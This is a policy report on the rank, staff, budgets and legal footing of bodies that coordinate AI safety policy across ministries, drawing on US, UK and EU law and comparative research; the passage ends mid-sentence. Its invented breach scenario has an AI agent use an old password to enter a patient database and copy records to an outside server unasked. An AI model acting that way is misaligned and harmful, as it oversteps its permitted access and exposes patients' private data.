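# Rank, Staff and Budgets of Bodies that Coordinate AI Safety Policy

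## What does a coordinating body do, and what does it need to do it?

AI safety policy covers what governments do to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether people misuse a system, it malfunctions, or it acts outside its operators' control. The powers this requires are spread across several ministries and regulators, so governments set up coordinating bodies to get them to act together. A coordinating body is an organisation or group that is meant to align the decisions of several ministries, agencies or states that keep their own powers. Some are committees that meet a few times a year and have no resources of their own, while others have a head with a seat in cabinet, a full-time staff and a budget.

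Scholars of public administration have long studied what makes coordinating bodies work, mostly in other fields such as drugs policy, intelligence or arms control. Their vocabulary comes from those fields but applies fairly well to AI, because the basic difficulty, that one ministry's decision upsets another's plans, does not depend on the technology.

### Why ministries guard their powers

A single AI model can concern many parts of government. Security officials worry that attackers will use it to break into networks. The industry ministry wants the firm that built it to invest in the country. The science ministry may house the AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models and advises government on their risks. Consumer and data protection regulators deal with the people who buy the product, and if the developer is foreign, diplomats have to talk to its home government.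 These interests can conflict. For example, if security officials keep a model's weakness secret so that nobody exploits it, the consumer regulator cannot warn buyers about it.

Peters (2018), in *The challenge of policy coordination*, gives an example from another field. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security announced that Americans would need passports to travel to Canada and Mexico. It did not tell the Department of State, which issues passports and suddenly faced demand for millions of them.

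Officials often hold back from coordinating even when they know better, and Peters lists several reasons. They hoard information because it gives them power inside a bureaucracy, and they fear for their budgets and posts. Performance targets reward what an organisation achieves alone, and auditors dislike joint programmes whose money they cannot trace. Professional training also leads officials to see the same issue differently. Health officials and police officers see illegal drugs as different problems, and a cybersecurity engineer and a trade official would probably differ in the same way over an AI model. Officials can resist coordination in good faith. As Bouckaert, Peters and Verhoest (2010) point out in *The Coordination of Public Sector Organizations*, agencies sincerely believe that their existing work serves the public, and they are generally right. Coordination requires them to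 give up part of that work for a vaguer common benefit.

### The main forms

The most common form is the committee, in which ministers or officials meet and try to agree. A committee is unresourced if it has no staff or money of its own and its members all hold other full-time posts. In the 2023 survey behind the OECD's *Steering from the Centre of Government in Times of Complexity*, 58% of the 26 countries reported using more ad hoc taskforces and other short-term groups than in 2019. The OECD also warns that such groups proliferate and need regular review.

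A lead agency is an existing ministry or agency that takes charge of a subject while continuing its other work. It starts quickly because its staff are already in place, but it has its own interests to protect, and the other ministries know this. A "czar" is an official with personal responsibility for one policy domain who generally answers directly to the president or prime minister. Peters notes that a czar can use that leader's authority to press the ministries.

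A government can also place a unit in the offices that serve the head of government and the cabinet directly, known as the centre of government. Ireland did this for child poverty in 2023. According to the OECD's *Building Centre of Government Capabilities to Steer and Deliver Complex Priorities*, the unit is in the prime minister's department, convenes the other departments, leads a network of senior officials and brings child poverty into the budget process through cross-government reports. It manages no budget or programmes.

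A statutory authority is a body created by law with its own powers, such as the power to inspect or license. It can decide some matters without asking the ministries, but it has to coordinate with them on everything outside its powers.

Some governments have merged ministries to avoid having to coordinate them, but the same difficulties tend to reappear inside the merged ministry. Peters observes that the US Department of Defense has existed since 1947, yet its four services still keep their own cultures and do not always work well together. Mergers are also disruptive. When Estonia rearranged its ministries in 2023, most visibly to create a Climate Ministry, the change affected about 700 of some 2,500 civil servants, according to the OECD. AI touches nearly every ministry, so a merger to handle it would have to include most of the government.

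### Five endowments

People who call for a "strong" AI body often mean several things at once. A body's form does not determine its powers and resources. Canada has a cabinet committee with a basis in legislation, while the Irish office has access to the prime minister but no programme money. It helps to distinguish five kinds of powers and resources.

Rank is the political standing of the person who heads the body, such as a seat in cabinet or direct access to the head of government. It could affect who attends meetings and how quickly a dispute reaches someone able to settle it, but it does not produce analysis. Peters writes that ministers without portfolio, who sit in cabinet but run no ministry, can bargain across departments because they have none to defend, while junior ministers with a similar brief that spans departments usually have little to offer the colleagues whose cooperation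 they need.

Dedicated staff are people whose main job is the work of the coordinating body, whether it employs or borrows them. They could preserve knowledge of its past work, prepare options before meetings and check what ministries claim. Checking claims about AI takes scarce technical skill, so two people who can read a model's logs may be more useful than ten generalists.

A body's own budget is money for its running costs and programmes. The body can use it to pay for things that every ministry needs but none will fund, such as a shared testing facility, and to compensate a ministry that loses by an agreement. Budget authority over others is the power to set, certify or block the budgets of the agencies that the body coordinates, or to move their money. A body could have or lack this power whatever the size of its own budget. Within the limits of budget law, it could use the power to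 penalise a ministry that signs a plan and then ignores it.

A body has statutory footing when legislation establishes it and sets out its powers, so the executive alone cannot abolish it. This helps it survive a change of government. A statute can also require others to give the body information. The drawback, which may be serious for AI, is that parliament has to amend the law when the technology outgrows it.

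### How close can coordination get?

In 1994 Les Metcalfe, a scholar of public management, published a nine-step scale for judging how closely ministries work together. He developed it for the European Union, but Peters considers it relevant to almost any government. The table lists his steps from lowest to highest, each with an invented example about rules on the use of AI in public services.

| Step | Metcalfe's description | Illustration |
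|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ministers decide independently | Each ministry writes its own rules |
| 2 | Communication with other ministers | Ministries send each other their rules |
| 3 | Consultation with other ministers | A ministry asks for comments on a draft |
| 4 | Avoiding divergences among ministers | Ministries delete clauses that contradict each other |
| 5 | Search for agreement among ministers | They negotiate one set of rules |
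| 6 | Arbitration of policy differences | Someone settles the points still in dispute |
| 7 | Setting limits on ministerial action | The cabinet fixes a minimum that no ministry may undercut |
| 8 | Establishing central priorities | The government decides which AI risks come first |
| 9 | Government strategy | All ministries work from one common plan |

Peters judges that very few groups of organisations reach the top step. Rank, staff and budget plausibly matter at different steps. Steps 2 and 3 mostly require staff time. Arbitration requires a person whose ruling ministers will accept, and limits on ministers require the backing of the cabinet, a budget power or a law.

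A higher step on the scale is not always better. Peters defends some redundancy where failure would be grave. National security systems, for example, use several sets of sensors so that one can catch what another misses or expose a false alarm. Having two teams test the same AI model separately looks wasteful on an organisation chart but may be worth paying for. The scale also doesn't measure safety, since a government could reach step 9 with a bad plan. Researchers who compare countries have trouble measuring even coordination itself.

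The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished negative from positive coordination in the 1970s and returned to the distinction in *Games Real Actors Could Play* (1994). In negative coordination, one ministry designs a policy and the others check only that it does not hurt them. In positive coordination, the ministries design the policy together and look for one better than any would have produced alone.

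Governments mostly use negative coordination, which takes little effort. *Central Government Coordination in Denmark, Germany and Sweden* (Hustedt and Tiessen 2006), which draws mainly on earlier literature, found it to be the dominant pattern in all three countries. *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks* (Scharpf and Mohr 1994) explains how it works in Germany. The cabinet is generally unwilling to act while departments are in open conflict, so a ministry trims its proposal until nobody objects. Each added veto leaves less room for anything new. Suppose that the interests of *n* ministries are unrelated and that one of them puts forward a random proposal that suits itself. The chance that all the others accept is then 1/2^(*n*−1), which is one in two with two ministries and one in 32 with six. Real ministries redraft and trade, so these figures are not forecasts.

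Positive coordination fails for another reason. Scharpf and Mohr describe German interdepartmental task forces whose members had to invent joint solutions while protecting their home departments. Inventing solutions requires members to share what they know, but those who do so risk being exploited by others who withhold information to protect their departments. Members of an unresourced committee on AI would be in the same position.

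Scharpf and Mohr then tested combinations of methods in a computer simulation. Relatively small groups achieved fairly large gains with moderate effort when they designed policy jointly but had to win the consent of everyone outside the group, either by avoiding harm to them or by compensating them. Although this result comes from a simulation, Scharpf and Mohr say the pattern is common in real policymaking. For an AI body, it would suggest having a small core team draft policy and giving a wider circle of ministries the right to object, rather than having twenty ministries draft it together.

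The shadow of hierarchy, the credible prospect that a superior will impose a decision if the parties do not agree on one, often keeps such negotiations from going on indefinitely. Scharpf (1993), in *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen*, argued that negotiating inside a hierarchy or an established network of cooperation makes joint design possible in more cases and also restrains the parties from harming one another. Börzel (2007), in *European Governance*, applied the idea to the European Union. Member states negotiate over how to carry out much of EU law knowing that the European Commission can take them to court. The EU has no police force to compel them, but the prospect of a binding judgment puts enough pressure on them to reach agreement.

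A seat in cabinet gives the head of an AI body little leverage unless ministries believe the prime minister will settle disputes between them. If the prime minister never does, a ministry that prefers no decision can get its way by waiting.

### An invented breach, handled twice

Suppose a billing company uses an AI agent, a program that runs on an AI model and carries out long tasks by itself, to match invoices with a national health agency. The agent finds an old password, enters the agency's patient database and copies records to an outside server, though nobody told it to. A foreign firm built the model, and four other public agencies use the same product.

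The unresourced committee has members from six ministries, and its chair also works full-time as a deputy director in the science ministry. The health agency reports the break-in to the government's cybersecurity unit, as its manual requires, and the chair hears of it two days later from a friend. She calls a meeting, but the security ministry's delegate will not share the logs. The AI safety institute could reproduce the agent's behaviour, but each ministry thinks another should pay for the test.

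Meanwhile someone has to decide whether the four other agencies should switch the product off. The security delegate says they should. The industry delegate fears that the developer will cancel an investment, and the foreign ministry wants to speak to its home government first. The chair can refer the dispute to her minister, but he only has the same rank as the other ministers. After nine days the committee agrees on a letter that advises agencies to "review their use" of AI agents, which is negative coordination, around step 4 on Metcalfe's scale. Two agencies switch the product off on their own authority.

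Suppose the same breach falls to a body with a cabinet-level head, fifteen staff and a modest budget, but no statute and no power over other ministries' money. A duty officer learns of the break-in the same afternoon, because the staff had earlier persuaded the cybersecurity unit to copy them in on any case that involves AI. This depends on dedicated staff and hardly at all on rank; a well-organised committee with one full-time secretary might have managed as much. When the security ministry again refuses to share the logs, the head telephones its minister, who takes the call because of the head's rank. The logs arrive, and two of the staff have the clearances to read them. The body pays for the institute's test out of its own budget, which avoids the argument over funding.

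Three staff members work overnight with the health and security ministries on the decision about the other four agencies. They draft a narrower measure that lets the agencies keep the product but requires them to cut its access to stored passwords. The remaining ministries have until noon to object. The industry minister dislikes the plan, but he knows that the head will see the prime minister at two o'clock and that this prime minister settles such disputes, so he asks for one change and agrees. The agreement depends on both staff and rank, because the staff's draft gives the head something to put to the prime minister, and the meeting keeps that draft from going round the ministries for a week.

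The advantage shrinks after that. A lasting repair requires every agency to replace its old password systems at its own expense. All the ministers sign the plan, and a year later half the agencies have spent the money on something else. The head can complain in cabinet, but only budget authority over others would let the body block those agencies' next software purchases until they had done the work. Then the government loses an election, and the new prime minister, who has other priorities, closes the body and sends its borrowed staff back. Statutory footing would have forced her to ask parliament first, though she could still have left the post of head vacant.

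## What powers and money can the law give a coordinating body?

The new prime minister in the invented case could close the AI body because no statute established it. Countries differ in how much a government can set up without the legislature's approval. Legislatures also face limits on what they can grant. The US Constitution restricts how independent an agency can be, and the EU treaties restrict how much discretion it can have. American law is the most useful source on coordination itself, because Congress so often gives several agencies power over the same subject.

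### Four tools for agencies that share a subject

US agencies with overlapping responsibilities can consult one another, sign agreements, write rules together or let the president's staff manage their work. Freeman and Rossi compared these tools in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) and argued that coordination is often more promising than merging agencies, because it keeps the benefits of overlap, such as specialised expertise and agencies that check one another.

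Duties to consult range from a suggestion to a veto. Under US pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies when a firm applies to register a product, which adds little because the EPA could already ask them. When it writes pesticide regulations, however, it must ask the agriculture and health secretaries for their views, and if they reply within thirty days, it must publish their comments with its response. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydropower projects, may reject other agencies' recommendations only if they conflict with its legal duties, and it must publish findings that support the rejection. The EPA has a veto over the interior secretary's rules on coal-mining waste, which cannot be issued until it agrees.

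Formally nonbinding advice can work almost like a veto. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult the federal wildlife services about major projects, and an agency that disregards their recommendations risks penalties and a defeat in court.

For AI, powers in the middle of the range look most useful. A statute could, for example, require the medical regulator to publish a reply whenever the AI safety institute warned it about a model. The regulator would keep its powers but would have to give its reasons on record, and a court could examine them. Vetoes would bring back the difficulty that Scharpf and Mohr calculated.

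The most common tool is probably the memorandum of understanding, a short document in which agencies divide up work, arrange to share information or commit staff. In 2010, for example, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security agreed to appoint senior people from both departments to work on cybersecurity under the National Security Agency. Courts generally will not enforce these memoranda, even though they look like contracts, and an agency that dislikes one can stop cooperating.

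Freeman and Rossi describe a case in which a clear mandate from Congress did not achieve much on its own. Companies that wanted to build power lines across federal land had to apply to one agency after another, so in 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. The department signed a memorandum with eight other agencies in 2006, but little changed. The next administration negotiated for months, with a White House office taking part, before nine agencies signed a new agreement in 2009. The agreement set deadlines, required a single shared record and gave the lead to the departments that manage the land.

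Agencies can also issue a joint rule, which courts can enforce, but they seldom do. By one count, 139 of the 3,572 rules that federal agencies issued in 2010 were joint. The best-known joint rule concerned cars. The EPA was about to limit greenhouse gases per mile while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set miles per gallon, and their statutes differed. For example, the highway agency could let manufacturers pay fines instead of complying, but the EPA could not. The joint rule dealt with this by creating a separate route to compliance for small-volume manufacturers. The agencies also agreed on common tests and reports.

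Freeman had worked on several of the article's examples as a White House adviser, so she was not an outside observer. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also concluded that the two agencies had worked together much more closely than before. Conditions were favourable, since President Obama had already announced the policy and the major carmakers had promised not to challenge the standards in court. Freeman and Rossi accept that where conflict is high, joint rulemaking needs someone who can make the final decision.

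That person usually works for the president. White House councils bring agencies together, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, sends important draft rules to other agencies for comment. The comments often come too late, after the agency that wrote the rule has made up its mind. The review did not cover independent commissions when Freeman and Rossi wrote. President Trump extended it to them by executive order in February 2025.

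An agency decides faster alone than when it coordinates with others. Freeman and Rossi reply that the comparison should include the problems that arise when agencies decide separately, such as inconsistent rules and duplicated work. That seems right, although it is hard to measure the confusion that coordination prevents. Research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* found that agencies begin most joint policymaking voluntarily, without a formal requirement from Congress or the president.

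Freeman and Rossi adapted the article into a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. In June 2012 ACUS adopted Recommendation 2012-5, *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (2012). ACUS accepted their diagnosis that overlapping powers occur throughout government, and suggested reforms to joint rulemaking, agreements and consultation. The article's own proposals were practical and rather modest. Agencies would write coordination policies, share good practice, fund consultation properly, make their memoranda easier to find and track the total resources involved.

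The conference has since adopted Recommendation 2026-7 on how agencies should develop, carry out and disclose their agreements, according to WorkTraining's *ACUS adopts recommendations to enhance federal rulemaking emphasizing interagency communication and transparency*.

### Who may pay for a committee that Congress did not create?

A president can announce an AI safety committee quickly, but paying for it is harder. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008) traces congressional attempts to restrict spending on such groups back to 1842. The main rule today, section 1346 of title 31 of the US Code (official text on govinfo), bars using public money for the pay or expenses of a "commission, council, board, or similar group", and for staff whom executive agencies lend to it.

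The ban does not cover groups "authorized by law", military courts, or the president's contingent fund for foreign relations, according to FindLaw's *31 U.S.C. § 1346*. An agency may also pay the expenses of an interagency group that works on matters of common interest, but only if the agency has a representative on the group and nobody draws extra pay for taking part. Congress first gave this general permission in 1945, and GAO's *B-147637-O.M* describes it as the removal of a longstanding prohibition.

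Congress later withdrew much of this permission. By the late 1960s, Congress was concerned that agencies were using the permission to divert money into joint programmes that no statute had specifically authorised, according to GAO's legal decision *B-219742*. In 1968 it therefore added a restriction, or "rider", to the agriculture department's annual spending act. The rider, which has since become a regular, government-wide provision, forbids "interagency financing" of boards, councils, committees and similar groups unless a statute has specifically approved support from more than one agency. It exempts Federal Executive Boards, which bring together the heads of federal offices in a city or region.

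Section 1347 adds a time limit. An agency that has existed for more than a year may not spend money on its expenses without a specific appropriation or authorisation (OpenJurist, *31 USC 1347*). A president cannot avoid this limit by replacing an agency created by executive order with another that has much the same duties, because the law counts the new agency's age from the start of the old one. Other agencies generally may not spend their own money to take over the barred agency's work either.

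Suppose a president orders twelve agencies to form an AI safety council with eight full-time staff. The agencies can immediately form a committee without its own resources by sending representatives on their existing salaries. They cannot split the cost of the eight staff unless Congress has approved that arrangement. The Department of Commerce could host the council and pay the full cost if its own appropriation covers such work, because only one agency would then be funding it. But the staff would depend on Commerce for their jobs, so the other eleven agencies would have reason to doubt their neutrality. If the president made the council an agency with its own duties, section 1347 would also require Congress to approve its funding after a year.

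Congress has a defensible reason for these rules, which stop presidents from funding new programmes with money it approved for other purposes. But they place the tightest limits on what an AI body is most likely to need, a small shared staff and a shared testing facility.

### What a president can create and command

A president can use an executive order to set up a White House office or council, require departments to attend and give them deadlines. The order cannot appropriate money or create a new legal power over AI developers, and a later president can revoke it with another order. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI established a White House AI Council, and President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

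Some bodies without a statute last much longer. The National Economic Council and the Domestic Policy Council are both based on executive orders from 1993, and later presidents have kept them, presumably because they found the councils useful. A statute mainly protects a body from a president who doesn't find it useful.

Congress usually gives regulatory powers to the head of an agency rather than to the president, and lawyers disagree about whether the president may use those powers himself. The Constitution lets him demand written opinions from the heads of departments. He can also order them to work together, though they remain responsible for carrying out the order. If they disagree about what the law allows, an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel settles the question within the executive branch. Freeman and Rossi see some limits on the president's legal authority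 to compel coordination, but add that officials resist him "at their political peril".

The agency must still act within its statute and give adequate reasons. Freeman and Rossi expect courts to defer to a decision when coordination has improved the analysis behind it, but not merely because several agencies agree on it. An AI coordinator who called the EPA on the president's behalf could therefore get it to act faster, but could not give it a legal power it lacked.

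Congress can give a coordinator power over other agencies as well as access to the president. In 2004 it created a Director of National Intelligence with cabinet-level rank, authority to direct and coordinate the intelligence agencies, and some power over their budgets and staff. An executive order could confer the rank but could not by itself give a coordinator control over money that Congress had appropriated to other agencies.

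### Commissioners whom the president can dismiss

People who want an AI authority to withstand political pressure often propose an independent commission whose members the president can dismiss only for misconduct or a similar cause. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court made it very difficult to set up such a commission.

*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and its statute allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two of them, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. Six of the Supreme Court's nine justices ruled against her, holding the restriction on removal unconstitutional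 and overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove those who exercise it on his behalf. It counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: making rules with the force of law, deciding cases against businesses in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court for the United States. An AI authority that wrote binding safety rules or fined developers would almost certainly do at least one of these.

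The justices in the minority objected that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice, and that the majority had not explained its exceptions. One exception is the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld similar protection for the Fed's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI body would have no such tradition to rely on.

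A body that only tested models and reported to Congress may be a more useful option. Congress might be able to bar the president from dismissing its members at will, because the Supreme Court declined to define executive power fully and recalled an older contrast between the power to bring lawsuits and powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The Court did not decide whether such members can be protected. If so, Congress could give an AI body either binding power over companies or protection from dismissal at will, but probably not both.

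Congress can also slow a president down by requiring Senate confirmation of the members, a quorum, or a supermajority large enough that at least one member from the minority party has to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements could prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. That is a serious drawback for an authority that may have only days to respond when an AI system causes harm.

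The ruling may even make coordination easier. Independent commissions used to be among the hardest bodies for a White House coordinator to influence, and a president who can dismiss their members has much more power over them. There is no assurance, however, that he will use that power for safety. *Congress's Agency Coordination* (Shah 2018) found, by contrast, that statutes requiring agencies to coordinate can blur who answers to the president and make ordinary executive agencies behave somewhat like independent commissions. Duties to consult might therefore preserve a little of the insulation from the president that *Slaughter* took away, though Shah wrote years before the ruling.

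### Britain: easy to reorganise, harder to make permanent

A British prime minister can rearrange ministries with little help from Parliament. The Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 allows the monarch, acting on ministers' advice, to make an Order in Council that transfers functions from one minister to another or lets two ministers each exercise them. Either House of Parliament can annul a transfer order, but an order that dissolves a department needs the prior approval of both Houses. Many powers can move without an order, because statutes often give them to "the Secretary of State", a single office in law that several ministers hold at once.

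The act covers only functions that ministers already have. It cannot create a new power to inspect AI developers, and it cannot take powers away from a statutory regulator such as Ofcom, which oversees communications. A prime minister could give an AI safety minister useful existing powers within weeks, but would need a new act to introduce licensing or compulsory testing.

Ministers need less permission for work that doesn't compel anyone. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 Novel, Contentious or Repercussive* (2026), a revision of the official spending rules, says that in general they "may do anything that legislation does not prohibit or limit". Parliament must still authorise each year's spending. A guide from the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, dates this one-year rule to the 1862–63 session.

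In law, an annual vote of money has been enough to support much activity, but the Treasury accepts a further convention for anything meant to last. The convention arose after an MP complained in the Commons in 1932 that the previous government had spent money, in one case £300,000 in a year, expecting legislation that never passed (Hansard, *Expenditure (Parliamentary Authority)*). The Treasury and the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, then reached an agreement known as the 1932 concordat.

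The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The pre-emption of Parliament* quotes the agreement's terms. A specific statute should normally define a department's powers and duties if the department is to exercise "continuing functions". If ministers have used an annual vote to go beyond limits in an existing statute, they should amend that statute as soon as they can, unless the spending is for an emergency or will not continue. In 1995 the government confirmed that it still followed the agreement for "significant or recurring" expenditure (Hansard, *HL Deb 06 March 1995 vol 562 c6WA*, 1995).

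A taskforce that will last eighteen months fits comfortably within the concordat. A permanent body with its own continuing functions is "normally" supposed to get an act, which leaves room for argument, especially if a minister can point to an older statute that already covers the work. The UK AI Security Institute operates inside a ministry without an act of its own. The Attorney General told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that the concordat was the "recorded bottom line" of how the Treasury keeps spending accountable to Parliament. It works through the Treasury and the committees, so an AI body that stretched its terms would be more likely to face awkward questions there than an order to close.

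### The European Union: how much may an agency decide?

EU legislators can create an agency by regulation, but they cannot let it make open-ended policy choices. The restriction goes back to the European Court of Justice's 1958 decision in *Meroni v High Authority*. The High Authority, a forerunner of today's European Commission, had let two Brussels bodies run a levy on steelmakers to even out the cost of scrap metal. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, challenged the levy and won.

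Under what lawyers call the Meroni doctrine, the court allowed an institution to delegate only powers that it held itself, and only with the same duties attached, such as giving reasons. The institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could check against objective criteria, but not discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy, because that would shift responsibility to a body to which the treaty had not given it.

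The doctrine looked like a serious obstacle when the EU built up its financial agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. A 2012 regulation gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) an emergency power to restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The United Kingdom asked the court to annul the power, arguing in part that it gave ESMA too much discretion.

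The court refused in January 2014, in case C-270/12, because the regulation defined ESMA's power closely enough for judges to review its use. ESMA could act only if a threat to the orderly working of markets or the stability of the financial system had effects across borders and national authorities had done nothing or too little about it. It had to weigh factors listed in the regulation and consult the EU's systemic risk board, and its measures were temporary. The ruling means that an EU agency can, within such limits, take decisions that bind private firms.

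An EU AI agency could probably receive a similar power, for example to suspend a model for three months after a defined kind of incident. But legislators would have to describe the threat in advance, which is harder for AI than for share trading, where regulators already knew what a disorderly market looked like. If legislators wanted innovation weighed against risk case by case, it would be safer to leave that decision with the Commission and have the agency advise it. The EU AI Office does not face the Meroni limit in the same way because it is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency.

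The table sets the main legal bases side by side. Its entries describe the usual position, and a particular statute can depart from it.

| Legal basis | Durability | Funding | Binding power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum between agencies | Lasts while the agencies cooperate | Each agency pays for its own part; the rider restricts joint funding of a group | Courts generally will not enforce it |
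| US executive order | Any later president can revoke it | Usually a host agency or the White House budget; an agency needs specific approval from Congress after a year | Can direct executive officials within the law; no new power over companies |
| US statute, regulatory commission | Only Congress can abolish it, but the president can probably dismiss its members at will | Appropriations from Congress | Rules, penalties and lawsuits, as the statute allows |
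| US statute, investigative body | Only Congress can abolish it; protection for members may be lawful but is untested | Appropriations from Congress | Investigates and reports |
| UK office inside a ministry | Ministers can close it | Annual vote; continuing functions should normally have a statute | Only powers that ministers already hold |
| UK transfer of functions order | A later order can reverse it | Annual vote to the receiving department | Existing ministerial powers, in new hands |
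| UK statutory authority | Parliament must repeal or amend the act | Specific authority in the act plus an annual vote, or fees | Whatever the act grants |
| EU agency | EU legislators must amend the regulation | EU budget, sometimes with fees or national contributions | Defined powers that courts can review; no wide policy discretion |
| European Commission department | The Commission can reorganise it | The Commission's budget | Supports the Commission's own decisions, which can involve wider discretion |

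## What do comparisons across many countries and bodies show?

The law sets out what a coordinating body may do, but not whether more rank, staff or money helps it do that better. Comparing many bodies is the obvious way to find out. Researchers have scored dozens of governments and surveyed thousands of officials, but they have mostly studied procedures and opinions. Almost none of this work separates the effect of rank from that of staff or money.

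### Why a well-resourced body may look better than it is

A government that worries about AI will probably give its AI body a minister and a staff, but it will probably also fund its testing laboratories, pass new laws and tell ministries to cooperate. If coordination then goes well, the body may get credit for results that came from the government's concern. This selection effect arises because governments give resources to bodies on issues they already care about.

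Comparing average coordination scores can greatly overstate the effect of a staffed body if countries with strong political concern are more likely to have one. Suppose that strong concern adds four points to a country's score and a staffed body adds one. Suppose also that concern is strong in eight of the ten countries with a staffed body and three of the ten without one. The first group will average 1 + (0.8 × 4) = 4.2 points above the baseline, and the second 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The difference is three points, which is three times the real effect of a staffed body.

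The bias can also make powerful bodies look less effective than they are. Governments sometimes create a powerful body because their ministries are fighting or because something has already gone wrong. Such a body may have poor results even if it is useful, much as a good emergency ward has many sick patients. Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure concern or difficulty separately from the body's resources, which is seldom easy.

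Success is hard to measure too. Researchers can count meetings, but officials can meet without agreeing on anything. The number of contradictions removed from rules would be a better measure, and the amount of harm prevented would be better still, but harm depends on much that the body does not control. Serious AI incidents may also be so rare that a year without one proves little. Most researchers therefore ask outside experts or officials for their opinions. Outside experts can easily see organisation charts and official procedures, so they may give high marks to an office that looks impressive but that ministries ignore. Officials know more about what happens in practice, but they are judging work they took part in.

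A convincing study would change only one of a body's rank, staff or budget at a time, for reasons unrelated to how much the government cares about AI safety, and compare results before and after. Researchers can't assign cabinet ministers to countries at random, but a government with sixty public agencies could randomly choose thirty to receive a full-time AI liaison officer for a year. It could then stage the same mock incident in all sixty and measure how long the logs took to reach the people who needed them. Across countries, researchers could follow coordinating bodies that lost staff in a general budget cut and compare them with similar bodies that did not.

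### Scores for the centre of government

The Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Interministerial Coordination Report* (2022) scores 41 OECD and EU countries on aspects of coordination that include cabinet committees, informal contacts and digital tools. One indicator measures whether the office of the prime minister or president has the expertise to evaluate ministries' draft bills against the government's priorities. A score of 9 or 10 means the office provides regular, independent evaluations; 6 to 8 means it evaluates most bills; 3 to 5 means it has some expertise but does not evaluate bills; and 1 or 2 means it only registers and circulates papers.

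The written assessments often give the size of the office, which allows a rough check on whether larger offices score higher. Finland's has about 550 employees, the British Cabinet Office more than 2,000, and the American presidential offices roughly 2,500 professionals and a budget of $300 million to $400 million. All three countries score 9. Norway, with about 190 people, and Denmark, with about 80, both score 8. New Zealand, where a group of 12 advises the prime minister on all cabinet papers, also scores 8. France has several hundred people doing such work and scores 7.

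These figures are hard to compare because the Cabinet Office does much besides checking bills, and New Zealand's 12 advisers are one group in a larger department. Still, there is no sign in these figures that a government needs hundreds of people to score well. A small expert group with a right to see every cabinet paper may be enough, at least for this task.

Even a stronger correlation would have been weak evidence that resources improve coordination, because the indicator partly measures resources. The assessors justify Canada's score of 9 by the prestige and skill of its central staff, and Australia's score partly by its department's "significant resources".

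Some scores also fit their definitions loosely. The assessment of Norway, which scores 8, describes an office that is not supposed to evaluate proposals in detail. The French assessors doubt that their country's checks amount to evaluation at all. The United States scores 9, although its assessors considered the first Trump White House "vastly inferior in expertise and organization" to any modern predecessor. The next administration reversed the decline. The formal structure was much the same under both presidents, so an organisation chart would not have shown the change.

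Even an exact number can be difficult to interpret. In Sweden, a bill on economic growth in the mid-2000s went to parliament in its 56th version after the departments had coordinated over it. The number of versions could mean that the departments were thorough or that nobody could settle their disputes.

### What executives report

In 2012 COCOPS, an EU-funded project on public management in Europe, surveyed senior officials in central government, health and employment in ten countries. It received 4,780 replies, a response rate of 24%, ranging from 11% in the United Kingdom to 36% in Austria. *The Governance of Social Cohesion* (Lægreid, Randma-Liiv and colleagues, 2013) reports the answers on coordination.

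Over the previous five years, 35% of the officials saw coordination and policy coherence in their own field improve, 31% saw a decline and 33% saw no significant change. They were much more critical of coordination between policy fields than within them. Nearly half (49%) rated coordination with national bodies from other fields as poor and 28% rated it as good, while the figures were reversed for bodies in the same field. AI policy mostly requires coordination between fields, for example between a security service and a consumer regulator.

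When responsibilities overlapped or interests conflicted, two-thirds of the officials typically referred the matter up the hierarchy. About 44% set up a temporary working group, 32% chose a lead organisation, and only 17% created a more permanent body. Scharpf's shadow of hierarchy was evidently part of their ordinary work, which gives some support to the idea that rank matters.

But French and Spanish officials, who were the most likely to refer problems upwards (85% and 78%), were also the most likely to complain of poor coordination across policy fields (59% and 62%). Hierarchy may have discouraged them from solving problems themselves, or they may have had worse problems to begin with and needed a superior more often. One survey of ten countries is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

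Comparisons are also difficult because a country can rank first on the current quality of coordination and last on progress, as Austria does in this survey. Only 29% of its officials called coordination across fields poor, the lowest share in the survey, but only 22% saw improvement in coherence and coordination, also the lowest. Perhaps Austria already coordinated well and had little left to improve, or perhaps its officials expect less.

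### Municipalities with the same legal duties

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. *Explaining Coordination Quality in Public Service Delivery* (Kårtvedt, 2024) reduces this difficulty by comparing municipalities within Norway. They have the same legal status and must provide the same services, but each decides how to organise them.

He combined a government survey of municipal structures with his own survey of managers who ran services from preschools to waste collection. He invited 5,548 managers, about 27% of whom replied, and analysed the answers of 1,417 in 259 municipalities. They rated what cooperation with other services had achieved over five years. The eight items they rated covered problems such as duplicated work, tasks that nobody handled, inconsistent policies and poor exchange of information.

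Kårtvedt then tested whether these ratings varied with three features of the municipality:

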